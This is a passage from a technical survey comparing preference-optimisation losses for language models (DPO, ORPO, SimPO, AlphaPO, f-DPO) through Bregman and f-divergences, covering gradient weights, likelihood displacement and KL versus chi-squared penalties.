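A second mismatch, which matters more for language models, is that the log-odds and the logarithm are nearly equal when the probability p is small. The log-odds exceed the logarithm by −log(1 − p), which is then about p. For a paragraph with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, the two functions agree to some fifty decimal places, so the formula that Alfano and colleagues recover is indistinguishable from CPO with β = 1. Only very short answers are likely enough for the difference to matter. At a probability of 0.9, the logarithm is −0.11 and the log-odds are 2.20.

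### Likelihoods averaged over length

ORPO as Hong and colleagues define it does not have this problem, because it never uses the probability of the whole response. It uses the average log-probability per token, which amounts to replacing π(y|x) by

p̄(y|x) = π(y|x)^(1/m),

where m is the number of tokens in y. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It typically lies well away from zero, where the log-odds and the logarithm are different functions. *RainbowPO* (2024), a comparison of preference methods, also writes ORPO with p̄ in both the SFT term and the preference term. The formula of Alfano and colleagues leaves the averaging out.

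Failing to average over length can reverse the sign of the margin. Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens with an average probability of 0.6, and the rejected one has 200 tokens with an average probability of 0.7. The chosen response is far more probable as a whole, so the margin from whole-response probabilities is about 20 and the preference term has almost no effect on training. With averaged likelihoods the margin is −0.44, and training still has to raise the chosen response above the rejected one.

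Meng and colleagues use the same average, with the logarithm in place of the log-odds, in simple preference optimization (SimPO). It maximises

log σ((β/m_w) log π(y_w|x) − (β/m_l) log π(y_l|x) − γ).

Their reason is that generation roughly favours responses with a high average log-likelihood, while DPO rewards an increase relative to the reference. They found that after DPO training, the chosen response had a higher average log-likelihood than the rejected one in only about half of the training pairs. RRHF, an earlier ranking method, also averages over length, and combines the average with an SFT term and a hinge at zero, g(u) = min(0, u).

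SimPO's constant γ can be part of g, because log σ(u − γ) is an increasing function of u. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the margin reaches its target when the average token probability of the chosen response is 1.65 times that of the rejected one.

Length averaging is harder to fit in. The values p̄ do not form a probability distribution (two responses with p̄ = 0.6 already add up to more than one), so one cannot simply insert them into a Bregman divergence between policies. One can, however, keep the true probabilities and let the potential depend on the length of the response. For SimPO this gives

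φ⁻¹(p) = (1/m) log p and h(p) = Σ_y (1/m)(p(y) log p(y) − p(y)).

The Lagrangian argument of the previous section still holds when φ⁻¹ differs between responses, provided each φ⁻¹ is increasing and tends to minus infinity at zero, as these do. In effect, each response gets its own penalty strength, β/m. With β = 2, this is 0.02 for a response of 100 tokens and 0.005 for one of 400.

The reference has to change too. If all n responses had the same reference probability, the reference terms would be (1/m) log(1/n), which depends on the length m, so they would no longer cancel. They cancel if the reference picks every token uniformly from a vocabulary of V tokens. A response of m tokens then has probability V^(−m), and the geometric mean of its token probabilities is 1/V regardless of length. With this reference and these potentials, the derivation yields the SimPO margin exactly, and the same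 change works for the original ORPO. Both methods therefore belong to a somewhat wider class than the one Alfano and colleagues define.

*DPO Unchained* offers a justification for the average itself. It looks for the single probability closest to all the token probabilities in a response, where closeness is measured by the sum of one Bregman divergence per token. With the KL divergence, that probability is the geometric mean, p̄.

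### A reward shaped like a power

Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, kept SimPO's averaging and its constant γ but replaced the logarithm. Their implicit reward is

r(x, y) = β(1 − p̄(y|x)^(−α))/α,

where α is a number that the developer chooses. When α is close to zero, p̄^(−α) is approximately 1 − α log p̄, so the reward tends to β log p̄ and AlphaPO becomes SimPO. At α = −1 the reward is linear in p̄, and at α = 1 it is linear in 1/p̄. With β = 1, the three cases give the following rewards.

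| Average token probability p̄ | α = −1 | α → 0 (logarithm) | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.20 | −0.22 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.69 | −1.00 |
| 0.2 | −0.80 | −1.61 | −4.00 |
| 0.05 | −0.95 | −3.00 | −19.00 |

The columns are nearly equal for high-probability responses and diverge for low-probability ones. Compared with the logarithm, a positive α gives low probabilities more weight and a negative α gives them less.

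Gupta and colleagues reached this formula through f-divergences, by adding the averaging to the reward that Wang and colleagues had derived for one such family, the α-divergences. The formula nevertheless belongs to the power functions of the previous section. Without averaging, α = ½ gives 2 − 2/√p, which differs from −2/√p only by a constant and so produces the same Bregman divergence.

For α between 0 and m, the AlphaPO reward for each response, taken separately, meets the conditions for a 0-potential. When α is m or greater, the reward's integral from 0 to 1 is not finite. When α is negative, the reward has a floor at β/α, and the theorem does not apply. At α = −1 without averaging, the distance is squared Euclidean. The floor also limits the margin. With β = 2 and α = −1, for example, no policy can achieve a margin above 2. Gupta and colleagues trained models with α from −2 to 2, so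 part of their range lies outside the theory of Alfano and colleagues. They could use these values because they specify the reward directly instead of deriving it from a penalised objective.

The match with a Bregman divergence also depends on having no fine-tuned reference. In an appendix, Gupta and colleagues add one by dividing p̄ by the corresponding average p̄_ref of the reference. A Bregman penalty would subtract a reference term instead:

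- ratio: (1 − (p̄/p̄_ref)^(−α))/α
- difference: (p̄_ref^(−α) − p̄^(−α))/α

The ratio form equals the difference form multiplied by p̄_ref^α. In the logarithmic limit (α → 0), this factor is 1 and the two forms agree, so adding a reference to SimPO only gives each pair its own γ. For other values of α, the factor weights each response differently, so the two forms produce different losses. If the reference picks tokens uniformly, p̄_ref is the same for every response and β can absorb the factor.

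### Where the methods differ

The table lists the choices without constant factors such as β. "Uniform tokens" means the reference that picks every token with equal probability, and a = α/m.

| Method | φ⁻¹(p) | Mirror map h(p) | Reference | Outer function g(u) | SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log p | Σ p log p | fine-tuned | log σ(u) | no |
| R-DPO | log p | Σ p log p | fine-tuned, with a discount per token | log σ(u) | no |
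| IPO | log p | Σ p log p | fine-tuned | −(u − ½)² | no |
| CPO | log p | Σ p log p | uniform | log σ(u) | yes |
| SLiC-HF | log p | Σ p log p | uniform | −max(0, δ − u) | yes |
| RRHF | (log p)/m | Σ (p log p − p)/m | uniform tokens | min(0, u) | yes |
| SimPO | (log p)/m | Σ (p log p − p)/m | uniform tokens | log σ(u − γ) | no |
| ORPO, as recovered | log(p/(1 − p)) | Σ [p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)] | uniform | log σ(u) | yes |
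| ORPO, original | log(p̄/(1 − p̄)) | integral of φ⁻¹, summed over responses | uniform tokens | log σ(u) | yes |
| AlphaPO | (1 − p̄^(−α))/α | Σ (p − p^(1−a)/(1 − a))/α | uniform tokens | log σ(u − γ) | no |

The entries under "Reference" are partly a later interpretation. Hong et al. and Meng et al. dropped the reference model to save memory and computation, not to penalise distance from a uniform distribution. Meng et al. say that SimPO has no KL penalty, and that it stays near its starting model because of a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of large models.

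Seven of the nine methods keep the logarithm, two of them with a length-dependent weight, and differ from DPO in the outer function, the reference or the SFT term. ORPO and AlphaPO don't keep it, though ORPO's change has a practical effect only because of the averaging. The wider literature looks similar. *DPO Unchained* lists thirteen works that essentially keep the KL divergence or DPO's log-ratio, and only two, AlphaPO and the paper by Alfano and colleagues, that are clearly meant to move away from KL.

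The size of the numbers may be part of the reason. The logarithm turns a response's probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ into −115, which a computer handles easily and can calculate by adding token log-probabilities. With φ⁻¹(p) = −2/√p, the same probability becomes −2 × 10²⁵, and changing it by one per cent moves the margin by about 10²³. No ordinary value of β makes such a loss usable on whole responses. AlphaPO can use a power because it applies it to the length-normalised probability p̄, and Gupta and colleagues call combining their reward with length normalisation the critical factor.

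## How the distance weights each training example

A preference loss changes a model only through its gradient. The gradient of the general loss shows how the Bregman divergence splits each update between the chosen and the rejected response.

### The gradient weight

For one comparison, training maximises g(u). The margin u contains φ⁻¹ of four probabilities. The two that come from the reference policy stay fixed during training, so they drop out of the derivative, although they still affect the value of u. With π_w and π_l short for π(y_w|x) and π(y_l|x), and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the network's parameters, the chain rule gives

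∇g(u) = g′(u) β [(φ⁻¹)′(π_w) ∇π_w − (φ⁻¹)′(π_l) ∇π_l].

Language models work with log-probabilities, and ∇π = π ∇log π. Substituting this gives

∇g(u) = g′(u) β [w(π_w) ∇log π_w − w(π_l) ∇log π_l], where w(p) = p (φ⁻¹)′(p).

The function w is the gradient weight. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen response would move the network along ∇log π_w, so each update combines a fine-tuning step on the chosen response with a reversed step on the rejected one. The factor g′(u) scales both steps, which sets how much the comparison counts, while w sets the balance between the two responses.

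The weight w is also p times the curvature of the mirror map, because φ⁻¹ is the slope of each term of h. For negative entropy the curvature is 1/p, so w equals 1 at every probability. The table gives the weights for four inverse potentials when the chosen response has probability 0.2 and the rejected one 0.05. The last row uses AlphaPO's power-shaped reward without length averaging.

| φ⁻¹(p) | w(p) | Chosen, p = 0.2 | Rejected, p = 0.05 | Ratio |
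|---|---|---|---|---|
| log p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| log(p/(1 − p)) | 1/(1 − p) | 1.25 | 1.05 | 1.19 |
| 2p (squared distance) | 2p | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| (1 − p^(−α))/α, α = 0.5 | p^(−α) | 2.2 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Because β rescales both weights, their ratio matters more than their size. Squared distance weights raising the chosen response four times as heavily as lowering the rejected one. With α = 0.5, lowering the rejected response is weighted twice as heavily as raising the chosen one.

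A weight that increases with p gives the more probable response the larger update, and one that decreases with p gives it to the less probable response. If the chosen response had probability 0.05 and the rejected one 0.2, squared distance would mostly lower the rejected response's probability, while α = 0.5 would mostly raise the chosen response's probability.

The balance also shifts during training. Under squared distance, the weight on a rejected response shrinks as its probability falls, and the update becomes similar to plain fine-tuning on the chosen response. With a positive α, the weight instead grows without limit, but if g = log σ, g′(u) eventually shrinks faster than the weight grows, so the push on the rejected response still shrinks towards zero. Alfano and colleagues describe the mirror map in general as controlling when updates are large or small, depending on the current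 values, and for preference losses w is the exact form of that control.

Under the logarithm, equal weights push the chosen and rejected responses equally per unit of log-probability. Per unit of plain probability, the pushes are proportional to the slope of φ⁻¹, which is 1/p, or 5 for the chosen response in the example and 20 for the rejected one. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) cites an analysis of DPO's gradient by Feng and colleagues, who found that DPO tends to prioritise lowering the rejected response's probability. That finding is compatible with equal weights because the two descriptions use different scales. Squared distance has a slope of 2 everywhere, so equal weights push both responses equally in plain probability.

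### Likelihood displacement

DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, including the one it is meant to promote. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. By their definition, it occurs when training reduces both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. This can happen because the loss depends only on the margin. In September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* still called it a critical issue for DPO and its variants.

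To isolate the effect of the distance, suppose that the model has no shared parameters, so each response has its own adjustable score (a logit), and that a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Under the logarithm, a gradient step raises the score of the chosen response, lowers that of the rejected one by the same amount and leaves all other scores unchanged. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise states that DPO makes no update at a response that never appears in the data. Under any other potential, the weights w(π_w) and w(π_l) generally differ, and the step also changes the score of every unseen response y, in proportion to (w(π_l) − w(π_w)) π(y|x).

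Suppose a third, unseen response holds the remaining 0.75 of the probability in the earlier example. For a very small step, the log-probabilities change at the following rates, per unit of β g′(u).

| Inverse potential | Chosen (0.2) | Rejected (0.05) | Unseen (0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | +0.85 | −1.15 | −0.15 |
| Log-odds | +1.13 | −1.14 | −0.23 |
| Squared distance | +0.45 | −0.01 | −0.12 |
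| Power, α = 0.5 | +1.11 | −5.94 | +0.10 |
| Power, α = 1 | −1.08 | −28.3 | +2.18 |

Squared distance raises the chosen response's probability almost entirely by lowering the unseen one's. With α = 1, the push against the rejected response is so strong that the chosen response's probability also falls, and the unseen response gains what both lose. The distance alone can therefore cause displacement, although the logarithm cannot in this setting because the chosen response's log-probability always rises at the rate 1 − π_w + π_l.

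In a real network the responses share parameters, and DPO does lower the probability of chosen responses. Razin and colleagues showed this in a simple setting, where a model had to agree or disagree with a statement in a single token. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell on average from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that became more likely were harmless variants such as "yes". They got similar results with IPO, which has the same φ⁻¹ as DPO but a different outer function.

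Their explanation is geometric. A language model scores each possible next token by the inner product of its internal state with a vector for that token. DPO moves the state along the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two vectors are similar, the subtraction cancels much of what they share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred token. Moving the state that way may raise a third token's score more than the preferred token's, even if the third token has the opposite meaning.

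The same reasoning applies to any inverse potential. A small gradient step changes log π_w in proportion to

w(π_w) ‖∇log π_w‖² − w(π_l) ⟨∇log π_w, ∇log π_l⟩.

This expression is negative, and the probability of the chosen response falls, when the overlap between the two gradients, divided by the squared length of the chosen response's gradient, exceeds w(π_w)/w(π_l), the ratio in the table of weights. At probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05, this threshold is 1 for the logarithm, 4 for squared distance and 0.5 for α = 0.5. With squared distance, the gradients can therefore overlap much more than with the logarithm before the probability of the chosen response falls, and with α = 0.5 they can overlap less.

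For losses based on the logarithm, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of the same form, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. To compute it, they sum the model's internal states over the tokens of each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum. A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly and that training on the pair is likely to cause displacement. In an appendix, they extend the analysis to losses that weight the two log-probabilities differently.

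In a larger experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs in which the preferred response was a refusal. The refusal rate instead fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented the drop and worked better than adding an SFT term. This suggests that data selection may matter more than the exact form of the loss, though they did not compare different Bregman divergences.

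Displacement can also happen when a response appears in several comparisons. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* shows that a DPO step raises a response's likelihood if its true probability of winning exceeds the probability implied by the current policy. A response that wins most of its comparisons can therefore become less likely if the policy already overrates it. With a different inverse potential, w(π(y|x)) multiplies this update. Since w is positive, it changes the size of the update but not its direction, although the potential also affects the implied probability of winning.

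*ACPO* (2026) tracked the implicit rewards of both responses while training vision-language models. Under DPO, the chosen response's reward rose briefly and then declined, while the rejected response's reward fell throughout. The paper's proposed method treats the two rewards asymmetrically, and it kept the chosen reward comparatively steady, so most of the change came from the rejected one. A potential with unequal weights also treats the responses asymmetrically, but the asymmetry depends on their probabilities, not on which one was chosen.

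### A penalty designed against displacement

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, tried to prevent displacement by changing the penalty. They used f-divergences, where a function f of the ratio t = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) gives the implicit reward βf′(t).

Pipano and colleagues start from the fact that the data contain only a few responses to each prompt. Restricting the penalty to those responses leaves the loss unchanged but may greatly change the optimal policy. Suppose some unseen response has a reward at least as high as every recorded one. The optimal policy then gives each recorded response at most c times its reference probability, where c is the ratio at which f has its minimum. For KL, with f(t) = t log t, c is 1/e, or about 0.37. They therefore require f to have its minimum at 1 or above.

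This criterion depends on how one writes f. Adding k(t − 1) to f moves its minimum, but the divergence stays the same because both distributions sum to one, and the loss stays the same because the extra constant k in f′ cancels in the margin. For example, KL can also be written with f(t) = t log t − t + 1, which has its minimum at 1 and so meets the criterion, yet the resulting loss is still DPO. The terms of a Bregman divergence always have their minimum at the reference probability, so every potential would pass an analogous test. The criterion therefore cannot be used to predict which losses will cause displacement.

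Pipano and colleagues chose f(t) = (log t)²/2, which gives the implicit reward β(log t)/t, and named the resulting method SquaredPO. They describe it as DPO with an adaptive penalty strength, β/t, which grows when a response loses probability. With β = 0.01, the value they used, DPO reaches a margin of 2.2 only when the log-odds between the two responses have shifted by 220. SquaredPO reaches the same margin when the rejected response falls to about 1/55 of its reference probability and the chosen one stays where it was. SquaredPO might help because its push weakens after a much smaller change, which leaves less room for displacement to build up.

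SquaredPO was tested by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts. Under DPO, 99.63 per cent of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch (one pass through the data) kept losing it in each of the next three epochs, compared with 4.21 per cent under SquaredPO. Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO.

GPT-4 compared the summaries with those of the original model. DPO's win rate fell from 51.8 per cent after one epoch to 34.7 per cent after four, while SquaredPO's stayed close to 51 per cent, which is barely better than the original model. Pipano and colleagues did not tune SquaredPO's settings, and their main experiments covered one model and one dataset.

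### Weights at realistic probabilities

The weights above assume probabilities such as 0.2 and 0.05, which whole responses rarely have. For example, a 200-token response with a log-probability of −200 has a probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷, even though the geometric mean of its token probabilities is e⁻¹, or about 0.37. The weights below are calculated from the formulas, not measured in any of the papers.

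| Inverse potential | Weight at the whole-response probability | Weight at the average token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 1 | 1 |
| Log-odds | 1 + 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 1.58 |
| Squared distance | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 0.74 |
| Power, α = 0.5 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 1.65 |

On whole responses, the log-odds again match the logarithm. The other two weights fall outside the range of single-precision numbers (about 10⁻⁴⁵ to 3 × 10³⁸), so one becomes zero and the other overflows.

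Rescaling by β would not solve the problem, because the weights also vary enormously between responses. If the rejected response has a log-probability of −210, squared distance gives the chosen response about 22,000 times as much weight, so the update is almost the same as fine-tuning on the chosen response alone. With α = 0.5, the rejected response gets 148 times as much weight as the chosen one. The imbalance between comparisons is even larger. Under squared distance, a chosen response with a log-probability of −50 has about 10⁶⁵ times the weight of one at −200, so only the shortest and most predictable responses would have much effect on training.

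The 0-potential condition of Theorem 3.1 limits how quickly the weight w can shrink as p approaches zero. The weight is the slope of φ⁻¹ plotted against log p. The condition requires φ⁻¹ to fall to minus infinity as p approaches zero, so the area under w from log p = 0 down to minus infinity must be infinite. A constant weight meets this requirement, but the weight 2p fails because its area is only 2. Any positive power of p also fails because its area is finite.

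The weight can fade more slowly with other potentials. For example, φ⁻¹(p) = −log(1 − log p) falls to minus infinity as p approaches 0 and has the weight 1/(1 − log p). This weight is 0.38 at a probability of 0.2 and 0.25 at 0.05, so it favours the more probable response by a factor of 1.5. At log-probabilities of −200 and −210, the factor is only 1.05. Such a potential remains usable on whole responses, but there it behaves much like the logarithm and offers little of the protection that squared distance gave in the small example.

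The mismatch in scale also affects potentials learned on simpler tasks. Alfano and colleagues searched for losses using simulated robots, where the inputs lay between −14 and −8 on the logarithmic scale. They report that the learned functions are less regular in shape outside this range, and a language model's log-probabilities for whole responses usually lie far outside it.

Length averaging brings the probabilities back to a range where different distances give noticeably different weights. If the loss applies φ⁻¹ to the average token probability p̄, the weight on ∇log π becomes w(p̄)/m, where m is the number of tokens. As p̄ rises from 0.2 to 0.8, w(p̄) rises from 0.4 to 1.6 under squared distance and from 1.25 to 5 under the log-odds. With α = 0.5, it falls from 2.2 to 1.1. These values are all moderate, so a single β can work for the whole dataset.

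The factor 1/m also affects displacement. Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one 400. Under the logarithm with averaging, the weights are 1/100 and 1/400, so their ratio is 4, the same as for squared distance in the first example. The probability of the chosen response then falls only if the overlap of the gradients is more than four times the squared length of its own gradient. If the lengths are swapped, the ratio is ¼, and averaging makes displacement more likely.

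### Whole responses or single tokens

A language model produces a response token by token, so a penalty can be applied at two levels. It can compare the policy and the reference as distributions over whole responses, or compare their next-token distributions at each position and add up the results. For KL, the two give the same number:

KL(π, π_ref) = E[ Σ_t KL(π(·|x, y_<t), π_ref(·|x, y_<t)) ].

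Here y_<t stands for the tokens before position t, and the expectation is over responses from the policy. This is the chain rule for KL. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's is a sum over tokens. Averaging each term over the next token gives the KL divergence at that position.

Squared distance has no such rule, as an example with two binary tokens shows. The reference policy gives each value of each token probability 0.5, so each of the four possible responses has probability 0.25. The policies in the table choose the two tokens independently.

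| Probability of the preferred value | KL, responses | KL, sum over tokens | Squared, responses | Squared, sum over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for both tokens | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| 0.854 for both tokens | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 1 for the first token, 0.5 for the second | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The last two policies have the same squared distance summed over tokens but different squared distances between responses, so no formula can convert one distance into the other.

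The response level and the token level differ far more for long texts. The squared distance between two distributions is at most the largest probability in one plus the largest in the other. If neither policy gives any response a probability above 10⁻²⁰, their squared distance is at most 2 × 10⁻²⁰, even if they never produce the same text. Squared distance therefore hardly penalises anything at the response level, while at the token level each position can contribute up to 2.

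Yuan, Khandoga and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond KL Divergence*, apply Bregman penalties, including squared distance, at the token level in reinforcement learning and report better results than with their baseline. They call the token-level sum crucial for keeping the computation tractable, because it runs over the vocabulary instead of all possible texts, which would be infeasible.

Alfano and colleagues write the penalty using the action distributions along a trajectory, which correspond to next-token distributions, but their proof and losses use the probability of the whole trajectory. This makes no difference for KL, but for other divergences the two penalties have different optimal policies.

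A token-level penalty also leads to a different preference loss. Under a response-level penalty, the multiplier λ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels between the two responses. A token-level penalty gives every position its own multiplier. Once the two responses diverge, they pass through different positions, so their multipliers no longer cancel.

One can still solve for the reward by working backwards from the last token. For squared distance, as long as every token keeps a positive probability, the result is

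r(x, y) = β Σ_t [S(π_t, y_t) − S(π_ref,t, y_t)] + c(x), where S(p, z) = 2p(z) − Σ_v p(v)².

Here π_t and π_ref,t are the next-token distributions at position t, and the sum in S runs over the whole vocabulary. The model already computes these distributions, so the loss remains practical. S is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule.

*DPO Unchained* warns about losing properness, which matters for single tokens, though it matters little for whole responses. In the example with two binary tokens, suppose that β = 1 and that one response has a reward of 1 while the other three have a reward of 0. The optimal policy produces the first token of the rewarded response with probability 0.656, and then its second token with probability 0.75. With the sums of squares, the formula gives the correct reward gap of 1 between this response and one that starts with the other token, but without them it gives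 1.125.

For KL, S is the logarithm of the token's probability. It needs no correction, because the logarithmic score is already proper. Summing it over the tokens gives the log-probability of the response, so DPO has the same loss at the token and response levels.

### Length corrections from two divergences

A Bregman divergence can also combine the token probabilities of a single response. *DPO Unchained* uses KL in this way to justify length averaging, and its Lemma 5.4 also covers the Itakura-Saito divergence. The divergence that combines the token probabilities can differ from the one that ties the policy to the reference.

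In general, we find the single probability closest to the token probabilities by applying the derivative of the divergence's generating function to each one, averaging the results and applying the derivative's inverse to the average. For KL, the derivative is the logarithm plus a constant, so the closest probability is the geometric mean.

The Itakura-Saito divergence comes from the function −log p, and equals p/q − log(p/q) − 1 for two numbers p and q. The derivative of its generating function is −1/p, so the closest probability is the harmonic mean, m divided by the sum of 1/p_k, where p_k is the probability of token k. *DPO Unchained* rewrites its logarithm as

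log π(y|x) + s m,

where s is a positive number that depends on the response. This has the same form as the length term in R-DPO, except that R-DPO uses the same constant for every response.

The lemma's proof also shows that s lies between (m − 1)/m times −log of the highest token probability and (m − 1)/m times −log of the lowest. If all 200 tokens have probability e⁻¹, both bounds equal 0.995, and the correction adds 199 to the log-probability of −200. This gives −1, the log-probability of a single token, as it should. The factor (m − 1)/m makes s depend slightly on length, so *DPO Unchained* suggests replacing s m with s(m − 1), which makes s exactly 1 in this example.

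The choice of mean also determines which tokens get the largest share of the gradient. Suppose a response has two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The last column gives each token's share when the loss uses the logarithm of the mean.

| Divergence | Mean | Value | Shares of the two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | geometric | 0.30 | 50% and 50% |
| Itakura-Saito | harmonic | 0.18 | 10% and 90% |
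| Squared distance | arithmetic | 0.50 | 90% and 10% |

*DPO Unchained* does not cover squared distance, but the same general solution gives the arithmetic mean in that case. The harmonic mean concentrates training on the least probable tokens of a response, and the arithmetic mean on the most probable ones. R-DPO gives every token of a response the same weight, as DPO does, because its length term does not depend on the policy and so drops out of the margin's gradient.

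## Why a Bregman divergence rather than another divergence

KL is both a Bregman divergence and an f-divergence. Wang and colleagues generalised DPO from KL to other f-divergences, and their method, f-DPO, is the main alternative to the losses of Alfano and colleagues. Both approaches include DPO as a special case, so preferring one over the other needs a reason.

### Ratios and differences

An f-divergence averages a convex function f of the ratio between the policy and the reference:

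D_f(π, π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) f(t), where t = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) and f(1) = 0.

In f-DPO the implicit reward is βf′(t), a function of the ratio t, whereas in the Bregman family it is β times the difference between two values of φ⁻¹. The logarithm fits both forms because the log of a ratio is a difference of logs.

No other function does. Suppose that for all probabilities p and q

f′(p/q) = φ⁻¹(p) − φ⁻¹(q) + k,

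where k is a constant that would cancel in the margin. Differentiating with respect to p gives f″(p/q)/q = (φ⁻¹)′(p), and setting q = p gives (φ⁻¹)′(p) = f″(1)/p. The inverse potential must therefore be a multiple of log p plus a constant, and the penalty is KL. Alfano and colleagues state this result without a proof. It concerns KL(π, π_ref), often called reverse KL. Forward KL, which swaps the two distributions, is an f-divergence with f′(t) = −1/t, and no potential reproduces it.

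The gradient weights differ in the same way. In f-DPO, the weight on a response is t f″(t), which depends only on the ratio t. The Bregman weight w(p) depends only on the probability p, so a weight can have both forms only if it is constant.

For language models, the ratio of policy to reference probability equals 1 for every response at the start of training, however improbable the response, so f-DPO can apply a power function to whole responses without the overflow that the same power causes in a Bregman loss. An f-divergence is also unaffected by meaningless differences between responses. Suppose a response can end with or without a blank line, and the policy and the reference each give the two endings equal probability. Counting the endings as two responses leaves every f-divergence unchanged, but it halves that response's contribution to the squared distance and raises its contribution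 by 41 per cent under φ⁻¹(p) = −2/√p.

The gap between the families narrows if the mirror map may depend on the reference. For a fixed π_ref and a differentiable f, take

h(π) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) f(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

For a fixed reference, the Bregman divergence from π_ref generated by h(π) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) f(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) equals D_f(π, π_ref), because f(1) = 0 and the tangent term vanishes when both distributions sum to one. Each response then has its own inverse potential, f′(p/π_ref(y|x)), much as each response has its own potential in SimPO. KL is therefore the only divergence that belongs to both families if one potential must serve every response and every reference. Within a single round, f-DPO is also a mirror-descent step, and the two families differ only when the reference changes.

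The two families also coincide when the reference policy is uniform. With n possible responses, the ratio of the policy to the reference is nπ(y|x), so the f-DPO reward depends only on the policy's probability, and setting φ⁻¹(p) = f′(np) gives the same margin. Alfano and colleagues conclude that their search over one-step losses covered both families.

However, the factor n can matter a great deal. β can absorb it for a power function, but not for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL with f′(t) = log(2t/(1 + t)). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 200 tokens, a uniform reference gives each response a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴⁰. A response with probability 10⁻⁸⁷ then has a ratio of 10⁸⁵³, where f′ is flat at log 2, so the margin between any two ordinary responses is practically zero. The equivalence holds mathematically, but it turns a usable f-DPO loss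 into an unusable one-step loss.

### Alignment and diversity in f-DPO

Wang and colleagues wanted other divergences because DPO and RLHF tend to make a model's answers less varied. They attribute this to reverse KL being mode-seeking, an explanation that *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) repeats. As a policy's probability for a response goes to zero, so does that response's term in reverse KL, π log(π/π_ref), so the policy can drop most of the reference's responses and incur only a limited penalty. The corresponding term in forward KL, π_ref log(π_ref/π), goes to infinity, so a forward KL penalty makes the policy keep some probability on every response the reference might give.

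For their main comparison, they trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. They then sampled 25 responses to each test prompt and measured how varied these were. Accuracy in the table is presumably the share of test pairs that the trained model ranks correctly. Self-BLEU measures how much the sampled responses overlap, so a lower value means more diversity.

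| Divergence | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | 67.2 | 12.25 | 0.880 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8 | 12.31 | 0.878 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.3 | 59.8 | 12.85 | 0.849 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 61.7 | 12.90 | 0.841 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.7 | 57.4 | 12.98 | 0.839 |
| Forward KL | 54.3 | 13.01 | 0.834 |

Diversity rose steadily from reverse to forward KL, as the theory predicts. Accuracy fell overall, although it was higher at α = 0.5 than at α = 0.3. The drop was large, and if accuracy does refer to pairs, forward KL was only a few points better than chance.

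In a test on film reviews with GPT-2-large, f-DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at the same divergence from the reference model, even though PPO trained on the true reward. Wang and colleagues also proved that a small divergence between two models limits the difference in their calibration error, which measures the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In their experiments, calibration error grew during training, but more slowly with a larger β.

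These results date from 2023 and come from small models, but Alfano and colleagues cite them as their reason for choosing the Bregman family. They wanted something better than KL, and f-DPO had found KL the most accurate of the f-divergences it tried, so they turned to a different generalisation. This explains where they searched, but it doesn't show that Bregman divergences are better, and with g = log σ their search led back to KL.

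### A chi-squared penalty against over-optimisation

The best theoretical case for replacing KL comes from work on f-divergences. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) studies over-optimisation, where a policy's score under the learned reward function keeps rising while the true quality of its answers falls. This happens because the policy drifts to responses outside the data, whose quality the learned reward overestimates.

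How much these errors can hurt depends on the coverage coefficient

C = Σ_y π(y|x)²/π_ref(y|x),

the average of the ratio t under the policy. It equals 1 when the policy is the reference and grows as the policy moves to responses that the reference rarely gives. Let e(y) be the error in the estimated reward of y. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error under the policy is at most √C times the root-mean-square error under the reference. If the preference data come from the reference, the second factor shrinks as the dataset grows, and C then determines how well the reward estimate carries over to the new policy.

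The chi-squared divergence, ½ Σ_y π_ref(y|x)(t − 1)², equals (C − 1)/2, so penalising it limits C directly. Penalising the KL divergence limits C only weakly. If a policy raises a response's probability from 10⁻⁶ to 0.1, that response adds 1.15 to the KL divergence and 10,000 to C.

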